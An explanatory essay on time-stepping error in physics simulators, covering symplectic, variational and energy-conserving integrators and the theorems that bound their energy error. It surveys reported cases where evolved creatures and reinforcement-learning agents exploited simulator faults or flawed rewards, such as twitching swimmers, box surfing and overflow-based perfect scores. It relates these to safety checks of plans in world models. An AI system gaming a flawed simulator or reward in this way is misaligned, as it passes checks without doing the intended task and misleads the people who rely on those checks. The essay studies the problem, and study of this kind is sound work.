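# Do structure-preserving integrators stop optimizers from exploiting simulation error?

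## How time-stepping error changes the energy of a simulated body

A physics simulator computes how bodies move by advancing them through small steps of time. At each step, it calculates the forces on every body and then applies a rule called the integrator to update the positions and velocities. The rule is approximate because the forces change throughout the step, but the simulator evaluates them at only one or a few instants. As a result, a simulated body can speed up with nothing pushing it or slow down without friction.

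For many users, this energy error is a nuisance that a smaller time step makes tolerable. It matters more when a program searches for behaviour that scores well in the simulator, because energy added by the error helps with almost any task that rewards speed, height or distance. Numerical analysts have long had structure-preserving integrators, which are built to keep some property of the exact motion. A mass on a spring is enough to show how they differ from other integrators.

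### The spring, and two rules that get its energy wrong

Take a block of mass 1 on a frictionless table, with a spring between it and a wall. Two numbers describe the block completely at any instant: its displacement q from the rest position and its momentum p, which for unit mass equals its velocity. Together they are its state. The spring pulls back with a force −kq, where k is the stiffness, so q changes at the rate p and p changes at the rate −kq. The exact motion is an oscillation with angular frequency ω = √k, and the energy

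E = p²/2 + kq²/2

never changes. On a plane with q along one axis and p along the other (physicists call it phase space) the state travels round and round one ellipse.

A simulator replaces this smooth motion with a list of states at times 0, h, 2h and so on, where h is the step size. Accuracy depends on the product ωh, which measures how much of a swing one step covers. At ωh = 0.1, a full swing takes about 63 steps.

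The oldest integrator, explicit Euler, dates from 1768. It evaluates both rates at the start of the step and holds them fixed until the end:

q' = q + hp, p' = p − hkq.

Put the new values into the energy formula. The terms in pq cancel, and what remains is E' = (1 + h²k)E, or

E' = (1 + (ωh)²)E.

Explicit Euler multiplies the block's energy by the same factor at every step, wherever the block is in its swing. The energy grows because each step follows a tangent to the state's ellipse and so always ends outside it. At ωh = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps (about one and a half swings) the energy is 2.7 times what it was. Halving the step size takes twice the computation, and the energy still grows by a factor of 1.65 over the same simulated time.

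A more accurate ordinary method slows the energy growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. At each step, the second-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates the force twice and multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (ωh)⁴/4. Over the same 100 steps, the energy grows by only 0.25%, but the growth still compounds. *Time-symmetry, symplecticity and stability of Euler-Maclaurin and Lanczos-Dyche integration* (2019) shows both methods spiralling outwards on this oscillator, the second-order one more slowly.

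Implicit Euler evaluates the rates at the end of the step instead:

q' = q + hp', p' = p − hkq'.

The unknown new values now appear on both sides, so the program has to solve for them. These equations are explicit Euler run backwards in time, so each step divides the energy by the factor by which explicit Euler would multiply it, giving E' = E/(1 + (ωh)²). After 100 steps at ωh = 0.1, the block has 37% of its energy left. Engineers often accept this damping because it keeps a simulation from blowing up. But it is still an error, and it can make a design look better than it is, as when the integrator does part of the braking for a controller meant to bring a swinging load to rest.

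Explicit Euler raises the energy and implicit Euler lowers it whenever the energy is a convex function of the state, not just for the spring, as Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024) note in *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*. Their paper is about game-playing algorithms that obey the same update equations.

Both changes are examples of energy error, which is any departure from the power balance, the rule that a simulated system's energy changes by exactly the work done on it minus the energy lost to modelled dissipation. Nothing does work on the free block and it has no friction, so any change in its energy is error. In a simulated robot with motors and joint friction, finding the error requires calculating the work done by the motors and the energy lost to friction.

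### A small change of order

Semi-implicit Euler differs from explicit Euler in one detail. It updates the momentum first and then uses the new momentum to move the block:

p' = p − hkq, then q' = q + hp'.

There is no equation to solve and no extra force to compute. Yet this rule keeps the following quantity exactly constant:

M = p²/2 + kq²/2 − (h/2)kpq.

After one step, the quantity is M' = p'²/2 + (k/2)q'(q' − hp'). The second update gives q' − hp' = q, so M' = p'²/2 + (k/2)qq'. Substituting q' = q + hp' and collecting the terms in p' gives M' = (p'/2)(p' + hkq) + kq²/2. The first update gives p' + hkq = p, so M' = pp'/2 + kq²/2. Substituting p' = p − hkq then gives M' = M, so the step conserves M exactly, for any step size.

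The true energy E = M + (h/2)kpq is not constant, because pq rises and falls during each swing. But the last term is never larger than ωh/2 times E, so for k = 1 and h = 0.1 the energy stays within about 5% of M, however long the simulation runs. The following table gives the block's energy as a multiple of its starting energy, using those values and starting from q = 1, p = 0.

| Integrator | After 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
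|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.010 | 2.70 | about 21,000 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.990 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.990 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

After a single step, the energies under implicit and semi-implicit Euler differ by one part in a million, so a one-step test would not distinguish the two rules. They differ in whether the errors of successive steps cancel or accumulate. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) plots the same comparison for 50 steps, showing an outward spiral, an inward spiral, and a closed loop slightly off the true circle.

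M is an example of a modified energy, a quantity near the true energy that the integrator conserves exactly or almost exactly. Physicists also call it a shadow Hamiltonian, as in *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017). The Hamiltonian is the energy written as a function of position and momentum. Modified energies come from backward error analysis, which involves finding a slightly different system whose exact motion passes through the computed states, rather than measuring how far those states lie from the true motion. For semi-implicit Euler on the spring, such a system exists and has its own conserved energy. Katona and colleagues show that this energy is M times a constant that depends on the step size and is about 1.002 at ωh = 0.1. Because a constant factor doesn't change which states share the same value, M works equally well for bounding the error.

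The modified system also oscillates about 0.04% too fast at ωh = 0.1, so the block reaches each point slightly early. This timing error, called phase error, accumulates even when the energy is bounded.

This protection holds only while ωh is below 2, where the curves of constant M are closed ellipses. Above 2 the curves are hyperbolas, and the state can move off to infinity along one of them while M stays constant. At ωh = 2.1 the amplitude soon grows by a factor of about 1.9 per step. Exact conservation of a modified energy therefore bounds the true energy only where the two stay close, which for this spring means a step shorter than about a third of its period.

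### Three families of structure-preserving integrators

A symplectic integrator preserves the phase-space geometry of frictionless mechanics. For the spring, this means that a small patch of starting states keeps its area when every state in it is advanced by one step. Vivek and colleagues check this using the determinants of the update matrices, which are 1 + (ωh)² for explicit Euler, the reciprocal of that for implicit Euler, and 1 for the semi-implicit rule, which they call symplectic Euler. With several moving parts, being symplectic requires more than preserving volume. *On Energy Conservation of the Simplified Takahashi–Imada Method* (Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel, 2008) studies an integrator that preserves volume but is not symplectic, and finds that its energy can drift. According to *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026), the modified system behind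 an integrator has a Hamiltonian, or modified energy, only if the integrator is symplectic. Under stated conditions, the energy error then stays in a narrow band for extremely long times, according to the summary of the theory in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021). The band can be much narrower than 5%. For the Störmer–Verlet method, the standard choice in molecular dynamics, Hairer and colleagues give the largest relative error on the spring as (ωh)²/(4 − (ωh)²), which is 0.25% at ωh = 0.1.

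Variational integrators are derived from the principle of least action, by which a body moving between two fixed endpoints follows a path that makes the action (kinetic minus potential energy, added up over time) stationary. Classical mechanics can derive the equations of motion from this principle, and the usual procedure then divides those equations into time steps. A variational integrator instead divides the action into steps and derives the update from the resulting sum. *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates* (Brüdigam and Manchester, 2020) does this for jointed robots, with outside forces included. Applied to the spring, the method fixes the positions before and after, lets only the middle position q vary, and requires that the discrete action not change to first order. This gives p' = p − hkq, where the new velocity p' is defined by q' = q + hp'. This update is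 semi-implicit Euler, so the spring's symplectic integrator is also variational. Every variational integrator is symplectic, and it also conserves the momenta that belong to the system's symmetries, provided that the discrete action has those symmetries too. The block has no such momentum because the wall breaks the symmetry, but a planet circling a fixed sun has angular momentum. In the textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, symplectic Euler conserves the planet's angular momentum exactly, while explicit Euler lets both angular momentum and energy drift in proportion to time. The planet spirals outwards under explicit Euler even though the chapter gives it a step 100 times smaller than symplectic Euler's.

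Energy-conserving integrators are designed to keep the true energy constant. One construction moves the block with the average of its old and new momentum, and takes the force over the step to be the drop in potential energy divided by the distance moved. Force times distance then equals the potential energy lost, all of which becomes kinetic energy. For the spring, this average force is −k(q + q')/2, and the method becomes the implicit midpoint rule, which is also symplectic. The two properties coincide in this way only for the spring and other systems with linear forces. On the planet problem, the midpoint rule remains symplectic but has an energy error of order h², so a designer generally has to choose between conserving the true energy exactly and using a symplectic method. Both choices have drawbacks, and Hairer and colleagues warn that an integrator that conserves only a modified energy,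 without being symplectic, has no guarantee about angular momentum over long runs. In practice, even an energy-conserving integrator is exact only to within rounding error and the accuracy with which the program solves the implicit equation at each step.

### From energy errors to exploits

An exploit is behaviour that scores well because the simulator is wrong and that would fail in the system being simulated. Explicit Euler makes exploits possible even on the spring, because the size of the energy error depends on what the body does. At h = 0.01 seconds, a soft spring with ω = 1 radian per second gains 1% in energy over a second, while a stiff one with ω = 10 gains 170%. A search procedure that can choose the stiffness of a limb, or how fast to shake it, can therefore choose how much spurious energy the limb gains. Simulated swimmers bred by an evolutionary algorithm gained energy this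 way, by twitching.

The same weakness affects safety checks that test a plan or safety claim in a world model, which is a simulated or learned description of the environment. Verifying a plan against a world model means showing that the plan's consequences in the model stay within stated limits. An optimizer makes small errors in the model matter because it compares a great many plans and keeps the ones that score best. This favours plans that score well because of an error, even if the error is negligible for a typical plan.

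Structure-preserving integrators look like a remedy, but to judge them we need to know which exploits they make impossible by controlling energy, momentum or phase-space geometry, and how strong that guarantee is as evidence that a plan is safe. Ruling out those exploits does not settle whether a plan is safe, because the simulated model can still be wrong. With the wrong spring constant k, semi-implicit Euler would hold the spring's energy in just as narrow a band, but around the energy of a spring that differs from the real one.

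## Reported exploits and where their energy came from

The twitching swimmers came from a project by Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who bred virtual animals inside a physics simulator. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the results on video: bodies made of rectangular blocks that swim, walk, jump and compete for a green cube. The program tested a population of creatures on one of these tasks, kept the best, and copied, combined and mutated their genes to make the next generation. The genes described both the body and the network that drove its joints, so both could evolve. A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tried well over ten thousand designs.

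### Sims's swimmers, jumpers and paddlers

Sims scored the swimmers on their speed through simulated water. The fullest account of the exploit is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Sims co-authored. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which handled ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, gaining energy from these errors that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

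The small parts make sense because a joint can shake a light part faster than a heavy one, and explicit Euler's error on a spring grows with the square of the frequency. In the system Sims published, each joint's maximum strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it connected, which limited the power a swimmer's joints could put into the water. The integration error added energy on top of that. Lehman and colleagues don't specify which Euler rule Sims used, but explicit Euler fits their account best, since the semi-implicit rule would have kept the energy of a free oscillation within a bounded range.

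By the time Sims published, he had replaced Euler integration in his simulator with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. This method takes a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step, estimates the error with an additional force evaluation, and adapts the step size to that estimate. It typically needed one to five steps per video frame of 1/30 second. The change was probably the patch for the twitching, though Lehman and colleagues mention only that Sims patched the exploits. It would have made twitching less effective, both because the method is far more accurate than Euler at any given step size and because faster twitching leads to shorter steps.

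The new method was still not structure-preserving. Applied to the spring from the previous section, Fehlberg's fourth-order formula multiplies the energy by about 1 + (ωh)⁶/187 at each step. At ωh = 0.1, the gain is about five parts in a billion, compared with 1% for explicit Euler. The gain compounds in the same way, but a creature simulated for ten seconds can gain little from it. At ωh = 1, about six steps per swing, the gain is 0.4% per step, so the protection depends on how tightly the program controls its error. The swimmers are therefore good evidence that time-stepping error can enable an exploit, but weaker evidence that the remedy has to be a structure-preserving integrator, since ordinary accuracy seems to have been enough here.

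The jumping creatures exploited a different fault. Sims rewarded height above the ground, and some creatures evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together. Lehman and colleagues report that certain corner contacts triggered an error in the code that detects and resolves collisions, and the error threw the creature into the air. A better integrator would not have helped, because it would only have computed the motion from the erroneous collision force more accurately.

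Some of Sims's creatures also reportedly moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like appendages, but the evidence for this is weaker. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles tells the story in *The Power of Simulation* and attributes the behavior to a bug in how the simulated physics defined conservation of momentum. Neither of the two technical articles that Sims published about the creatures in 1994 contains the story, and the page Hayles cites has only a general warning about faulty physics. She thanks Nicholas Gessler in her notes for many of the essay's ideas and for letting her see Sims's videotape, so she may have got the story from the tape or from conversation.

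The fault she describes is at least physically coherent. When two parts of one body collide, they push each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the collision alone can't set the whole body moving. If the collision code pushes one part harder than the other, the body experiences a net force and gains momentum as well as energy. The paddles could even be another version of the jumpers' corner collisions, although a corner collision with equal pushes could also launch a creature by driving one of its parts hard against the ground. A variational integrator would not have fixed unequal pushes, because it conserves momentum only when the forces respect the corresponding symmetry, which unequal pushes break.

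Sims did publish the general warning at the time. Hayles quotes him as saying that any bugs that let energy leak "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". His list of leaks included round-off errors, which may explain the mistake in a later retelling. *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), a popular post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes robots that twitch to collect energy from floating-point rounding errors. Rounding error comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits, and using more digits reduces it. Explicit Euler gains energy even in exact arithmetic, so a reader who believed the retelling and increased the precision would still have the exploit.

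### Step sizes that were too long for the body

Tim Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. They generally used a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, 1.5 to 7.5 times as long as the steps Sims's integrator typically took. They tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step size. Numerical errors built up until the part of the engine that holds joints together failed to find a solution. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the creature appeared to blow apart in random directions.

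The engine issued warnings when this kind of failure was near, so Taylor and Massey counted them and aborted the test of any creature that caused too many. They also aborted the test of any creature that had already exploded, which they recognised by signs such as very high velocities. Neither check changed the physics. They don't report whether explosions had raised scores before they added the checks, so this is a fault that the search repeatedly triggered, not a proven exploit. After working with other engines as well, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

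Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, which are bodies made of many small deformable cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computation by choosing its time step based on the number of cells. It estimated that bodies with more cells were less stable, so it used shorter steps for them. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the simulator take long steps.

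When time steps were long, the robots' lowest cells could pass into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them up to correct the overlap. This push added energy because the ground had done no work on the cells as they entered, and the robots used that energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. If the corrective push grows with depth as a spring's does, the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth. A cell falling at a given speed can get twice as deep in a step that is twice as long, so doubling the step can quadruple the energy gained.

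Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature, and adjusted the step-size calculation to reduce penetration. The behaviour became more realistic, but the account doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so we can't tell whether the step-size change alone would have been enough. The case shows that an optimizer can gain control of a numerical setting that the designers considered internal to the simulator. A symplectic integrator with the same step-size rule would have allowed the same cells to penetrate the ground.

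### Hide-and-seek and other later cases

Optimizers other than evolutionary algorithms also find such faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, gathers cases from across machine learning. One case comes from a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built in the physics engine MuJoCo. Two teams of agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and both could move boxes, ramps and walls.

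In the first versions, the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, took hold of a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so that it always blocked the seekers' view. This did not rely on an error in the physics. Baker's team enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

Later the seekers learned to surf. They brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues quote the team's explanation that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. This force stands in for legs pushing against the floor. Real legs on top of a box would push the box backwards, but the simulated force had no such reaction.

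An energy check would have missed this because the power balance holds: the force does work on the agent, and the agent gains that much energy, less friction. The error shows up only in the momentum, because nothing receives the opposite force. Brüdigam and Manchester's variational integrator would also have moved the agent along on its box, since it accepts outside forces and would handle a force that the agent applies to itself in the same way.

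The hiders also exploited a fault in the simulator. They pushed a ramp into the corner of the play area at a particular angle, and MuJoCo's contact physics let it pass through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it. The hiders won because the ramp moved somewhere it should not have been able to go, which a simulator could allow even with zero energy error. Dharna and colleagues give a cause for both the surfing and the vanishing ramps, but no patch.

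Their collection has one more case from simulated mechanics, in which Sumeet Batra and colleagues searched for as many different gaits as possible for a humanoid robot, classifying them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Simulations like theirs usually stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. When the team removed that rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, so that its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues later describe this as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but their account doesn't identify any bug. A real robot might well be able to move this way. Without a check of the contact forces, the case belongs with those in which the task allowed more than its designers intended.

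In one reported case, a controller trained inside a neural network's simulation of the game Doom found movements that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming. The controller exploited a flaw in the game rules the network had learned, which did not involve energy.

The 2018 collection also includes exploits of faults that no integrator could have fixed. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Some solutions called for a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a method that involved no time steps. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the energy model gave a very low value. The physicists patched the model, but the search found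 another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In development versions of the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers fixed, but they don't describe the bug further.

### When only the reward is wrong

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking are a useful control because they produced unwanted behaviour even though the physics was right. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to carry the motion further. When a thin pole topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a pole that is twice as tall scores twice as much without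 moving a joint. The energy came from the starting pose. The simulator started each creature upright, so the creature did no work to gain its height, and gravity turned that height into motion as it would for a real tower.

An energy audit of such a fall shows no error, and a better integrator only makes the simulated fall more accurate. Sims changed the test instead. Before measuring speed, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at its minimum height. In the competitions for the cube, he also made taller creatures start further back so they could not win by toppling onto it. Some of the final competitors still reached the cube by falling forward with an outstretched limb.

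Peter Krcah met the same problem when he bred creatures to jump in a different simulator. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being static towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced very tall creatures with scores nearly ten times as high. They were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top, and they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Lehman and colleagues also describe this case. Some of Taylor and Massey's swimmers started folded and unfolded in one direction, so their centre of mass shifted without their swimming anywhere.

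The behaviour alone doesn't always show whether the physics or the reward is at fault. A somersaulting tower looks about as absurd as a creature that knocks its corners together and takes off. To tell them apart, someone has to calculate whether the power balance and the momentum add up.

### The cases by source of gain

The table groups the cases by the fault that produced the gain. Cheney's robots depended on both the step-size rule and contact handling, but they are listed under the step-size rule because their bodies changed in ways that exploited it.

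| Source of the gain | Cases | Patch | Would a structure-preserving integrator have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stepping of smooth forces | Sims's twitching swimmers | Probably the change from Euler to Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg | Probably in large part, though the muscles that drive the twitching complicate the guarantee |
| Broken momentum | Creatures that hit themselves with paddles (second-hand); box surfing | None reported | No, the forces had no equal and opposite partner |
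| Step-size rule | Cheney's soft robots | More damping, a minimum body size, a new step calculation | No, cells would still enter the ground between steps |
| Contact handling | Sims's corner-knocking jumpers; ramps pushed through walls; probably NERO's wall-walkers | Bug fixes for the jumpers and NERO; none reported for the ramps | No |
| Reward or task | Sims's falling towers; Krcah's pole-vaulters; hiders who ran away forever; probably the hip-gliding humanoid | New scores, starting conditions or boundaries, where anyone made a change | No, the physics was right as far as anyone reports |
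| Faulty force or energy calculation | Feldt's aircraft brakes; Punch's carbon atoms | One model patch for the carbon atoms, after which the search broke another physical law; none reported for the brakes | No |

Only the swimmers clearly belong in the first row. This doesn't show that time-stepping error is a rare source of exploits, because the cases are not a representative sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from public descriptions. Both groups chose stories for being surprising, and neither counted the projects in which an optimizer found no fault, so their collections can't show how often optimizers exploit faults. Lehman and colleagues write that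 a gap between the intended and the actual reward is probably the most common surprise, but they base this on experience rather than a count.

A single well-described case is still enough to prove that an exploit exists. If the report also explains the mechanism, and the behaviour disappears when the mechanism is fixed, we have fair evidence of where the gain came from. Many reports don't provide this evidence. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a student's genetic algorithm produced a fitness curve that rose and levelled off exactly as expected in a normal run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot using a bug in the simulated physics to fly away. The report doesn't identify the bug, so the case is not in the table.

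The Tsukuba robot also suggests that the collections are likely to miss exploits that gain only a little energy. Its fitness graph looked normal, and the supervisor caught the exploit because the video showed the robot flying. A walking robot that got 5% of its energy from the integrator would look normal in both the graph and the video. Smooth time-stepping error can produce gains of that size, and finding them requires checking simulators systematically, as a 2026 audit did for robot benchmarks.

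## What the theorems promise, and on what conditions

Small energy gains are hard to catch after the fact, so it would help to know in advance that an integrator can't produce them. Numerical analysts have proved results of this kind for each family of structure-preserving integrators. The best-known result, for symplectic integrators, has conditions that many simulators don't meet.

### The long-time energy theorem

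Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, give the theorem for a symplectic integrator of order r. The order describes how fast the error shrinks with the step size: halving h divides the error over a fixed time by about 2ʳ. Semi-implicit Euler has order 1 and Störmer–Verlet has order 2. If E₀ is the starting energy and Eₙ is the energy after n steps, then

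|Eₙ − E₀| ≤ Chʳ for all times nh up to e^(c/2h).

The constants C and c depend on the forces and on the region where the motion takes place, but not on h or n. So the energy can wobble within a narrow band, but it can't drift out until a time that grows exponentially in 1/h. Halving the step squares that time, so a guarantee for 1,000 units of time becomes one for a million. But until someone works out C and c for a particular simulator, the theorem doesn't give the width of the band as a percentage or the length of the guarantee in seconds.

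The proof uses the modified energy. For the spring, semi-implicit Euler conserves M exactly, but for most systems the modified energy has no exact formula, only a series in powers of h. Sanz-Serna (2015) notes in *Symplectic Methods* that this series generally doesn't converge, so the proof cuts it off after roughly 1/h terms. The shortened modified energy then changes by at most about he^(−c/h) per step. Over a time of e^(c/2h), these changes add up to at most about e^(−c/2h), which is still tiny. The true energy differs from the modified energy by at most a constant times hʳ, so it stays in its band.

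Gauckler and colleagues simulated the sun and the five outer planets, counting Pluto, for 200,000 days with semi-implicit Euler. The energy error stayed bounded and proportional to the step size h, as the theorem predicts for a first-order method.

For ordinary integrators, the energy error typically grows like thʳ, where t is the simulated time, according to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*. This growth matters less in short runs. On the spring at ωh = 0.1, the Fehlberg formula adds about five parts in a billion to the energy per step. Each step needs six force evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, Störmer–Verlet could take six steps, each a sixth as long, with an energy error of up to 0.007%. Fehlberg's error would take about 13,000 steps, or 200 swings of the spring, to reach that level. Sims scored his walkers over ten simulated seconds, so a limb would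 have to shake 20 times a second to complete that many swings.

### When the theorem applies

The forces must be smooth and come from one fixed energy function. The exponential estimate also requires them to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Ideal springs meet this condition, but a ground force that switches on at first touch does not. The theorem also doesn't cover motors and friction, because they add or remove energy. Hairer and colleagues cite simulations by Cottrell and Tupper in which a non-smooth potential made the energy error wander like a random walk.

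The step size h must also stay constant. Sanz-Serna explains that the modified energy depends on h, so the theorem holds only if the program applies the same symplectic rule at every step. An error-controlled integrator like Sims's breaks this condition because it adapts its step size.

Changing the step size during a run can bring back the spring's steady energy gain, even when every step follows the semi-implicit rule. Because semi-implicit Euler conserves M, the spring's true energy changes by (h/2)k times the change in pq. Suppose a program uses h = 0.1 near the rest position and h = 0.05 where the spring is far stretched or compressed, because the force is larger there. While the block moves through the middle, pq rises from some value −s to +s and the energy rises by 0.1ks. While the block goes out to its furthest point and back, pq falls from +s to −s, but the energy falls by only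 0.05ks. With k = 1 and the switch placed where q and p are equal in size, the energy grows by about 5% every half-swing and doubles in about seven swings.

Keeping the step size fixed within each run avoids this problem, even if it differs between runs. But if the optimizer can influence the step size, as evolution did with Cheney's soft robots, it can also affect the width of the energy band.

The step must be short compared with the fastest vibration in the system. The constant c in the theorem is inversely proportional to a measure of how sharply the forces vary, which for a vibrating system is the highest frequency. A single stiff spring can therefore weaken the guarantee for a whole robot. For one spring, Störmer–Verlet and semi-implicit Euler are both stable only when ωh is below 2, but a stable simulation can still have a large energy error. By Hairer and colleagues' formula, Störmer–Verlet's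 largest error is 33% at ωh = 1 and more than 900% at ωh = 1.9. At ωh = 1, a block launched from the rest position can travel up to 15% too far, and an optimizer rewarded for reach could use that extra distance even though the energy error never grows from one swing to the next.

The motion must stay in a bounded region, because C and c hold only for a given region. The spring always meets this condition because its curves of constant M are closed. For planets, the region must also exclude close encounters, because gravity grows without limit as two point masses approach each other. A robot that keeps walking across a plain eventually leaves any bounded region, but this does no harm on perfectly uniform ground, where the forces don't depend on the robot's position.

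Finally, the program must solve its equations accurately. Sanz-Serna notes that no explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic. Semi-implicit Euler and Störmer–Verlet are explicit and symplectic when the energy is the sum of one part that depends only on momentum and another that depends only on position. The kinetic energy of a jointed robot, written in terms of its joint angles, also depends on its pose, so a symplectic method will usually have to solve for the new state by repeated approximation. If the program stops those approximations early, it no longer applies the symplectic rule exactly. If the leftover error adds one millionth of the energy at each step, it comes to 1% after 10,000 steps.

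### What happens without symplecticity

Symplecticity is sufficient for good long-term energy behaviour but not necessary. For Störmer–Verlet, Gauckler and colleagues point to a proof that uses only the method's time symmetry: a step forward followed by a step back returns the system to where it started. One might therefore hope that any method with time symmetry and volume preservation would also have good long-term energy behaviour.

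Hairer and colleagues tested this hope on the simplified Takahashi–Imada method, which has both properties. It modifies Störmer–Verlet by evaluating the force f at a slightly displaced position, q + h²f(q)/12, instead of at q. This makes the method more accurate but requires a second force evaluation per step. The method is generally not symplectic for systems with more than one degree of freedom (independent direction of motion).

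The results depended on the system. In a standard test problem with two degrees of freedom and a cubic term in the energy, the modified energy showed no drift over two million units of time. With a fifth-power term instead of the cubic one, the error wandered like a random walk in 98 of 100 runs from similar starting states. In the other two, it grew steadily over long stretches, one of which lasted 947,415 steps. A model of nine interacting particles showed only the random walk.

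These errors were tiny. In the 98 wandering runs, the typical error after 2.5 million units of time was about four parts in a million of the total energy. The experiments show that volume preservation and time symmetry don't guarantee bounded energy error, but they don't show that the drift would be worth exploiting at that step size. Still, an optimizer would not choose its starting states at random. If steady growth in the error raises its score, it will favour starting states like those in the two runs out of 100 that showed such growth.

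The study also includes a pendulum that keeps turning the same way under a slightly lopsided force. With one degree of freedom, the simplified method is symplectic, yet the energy drifts steadily. This happens because the formula for the modified energy gives a different value after a full turn, even though the pendulum is back at the same angle. If the angle instead counts up without limit, the formula gives consistent values, but the motion leaves every bounded region. Störmer–Verlet avoids this problem because its modified energy returns to the same value after each turn.

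According to the team's formula for the leading error, the pendulum, which starts with 3.1 units of kinetic energy, loses about 0.01 units of energy over 10,000 steps. The formula changes sign with the direction of motion, so a pendulum that spins the other way gains energy at about the same rate. An optimizer that controls the direction of spin could choose the direction that gains energy.

### Momentum, exact energy and the Ge–Marsden result

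If shifting or rotating all the positions together leaves every term of the discrete action unchanged, a variational integrator keeps the corresponding momentum exactly constant, however long the simulation runs. *Variational Integrators*, a Caltech thesis, derives this result, called the discrete Noether theorem, from the discrete action. Marsden and West (2001) also treat it in their review of these methods, *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*. For a particle of mass m attracted to a fixed centre, the constant quantity is the angular momentum q × m(q − q₋)/h, where the velocity is calculated from the current position q, the previous position q₋ and the time step h.

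The theorem implies that a body floating in empty space cannot push itself along if its internal forces depend only on the distances between its parts. It does not guarantee energy conservation in the same way, because that follows from symmetry in time. Noether's argument requires time shifts of any size, but a fixed-step integrator can shift its motion only by whole steps.

An energy-conserving integrator's guarantee about the model's energy is also exact. It is a stronger safeguard against energy exploits than the theorem for symplectic methods because it has no unknown constants or time limit. According to *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018), Juan Simo and his collaborators developed methods that conserve both energy and momentum. These methods do not preserve the symplectic structure.

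Suppose a system has no conserved quantities other than its energy and the momenta associated with its symmetries, and a fixed-step integrator respects those symmetries. *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (Ge and Marsden, 1988) shows that the integrator can preserve the energy, the momenta and the symplectic structure together only if it follows the exact path of the motion, though possibly at the wrong speed. *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) explains why. A symplectic integrator follows a modified energy. If it also conserves the true energy, the two energies can't be independent, because the system has no other conserved quantity, so they produce the same paths.

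For example, the midpoint rule has both properties on the spring. Its computed states lie on the true ellipse, but at ωh = 0.1 they move around it about 0.08% too slowly. For most systems nobody can compute the exact path, so the designer has to choose which errors remain.

Tupper's *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators* shows that no integrator can conserve both energy and phase-space area for every system with one degree of freedom if it evaluates the energy function and its derivatives at only a finite number of points in each step. Nearly all practical methods meet this condition.

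Tupper's proof starts with a particle moving freely along a line. An integrator that conserves energy and area must move this particle exactly, except for a constant error in speed. Tupper then adds a small hill to the potential energy, away from every point where the integrator evaluates it. The integrator moves the particle as before, but the true particle slows down as it climbs. A constant speed error can't account for this, because the true particle still moves at its original speed far from the hill. It is still unknown whether any integrator could conserve energy and volume for all systems with a given larger number of degrees of freedom.

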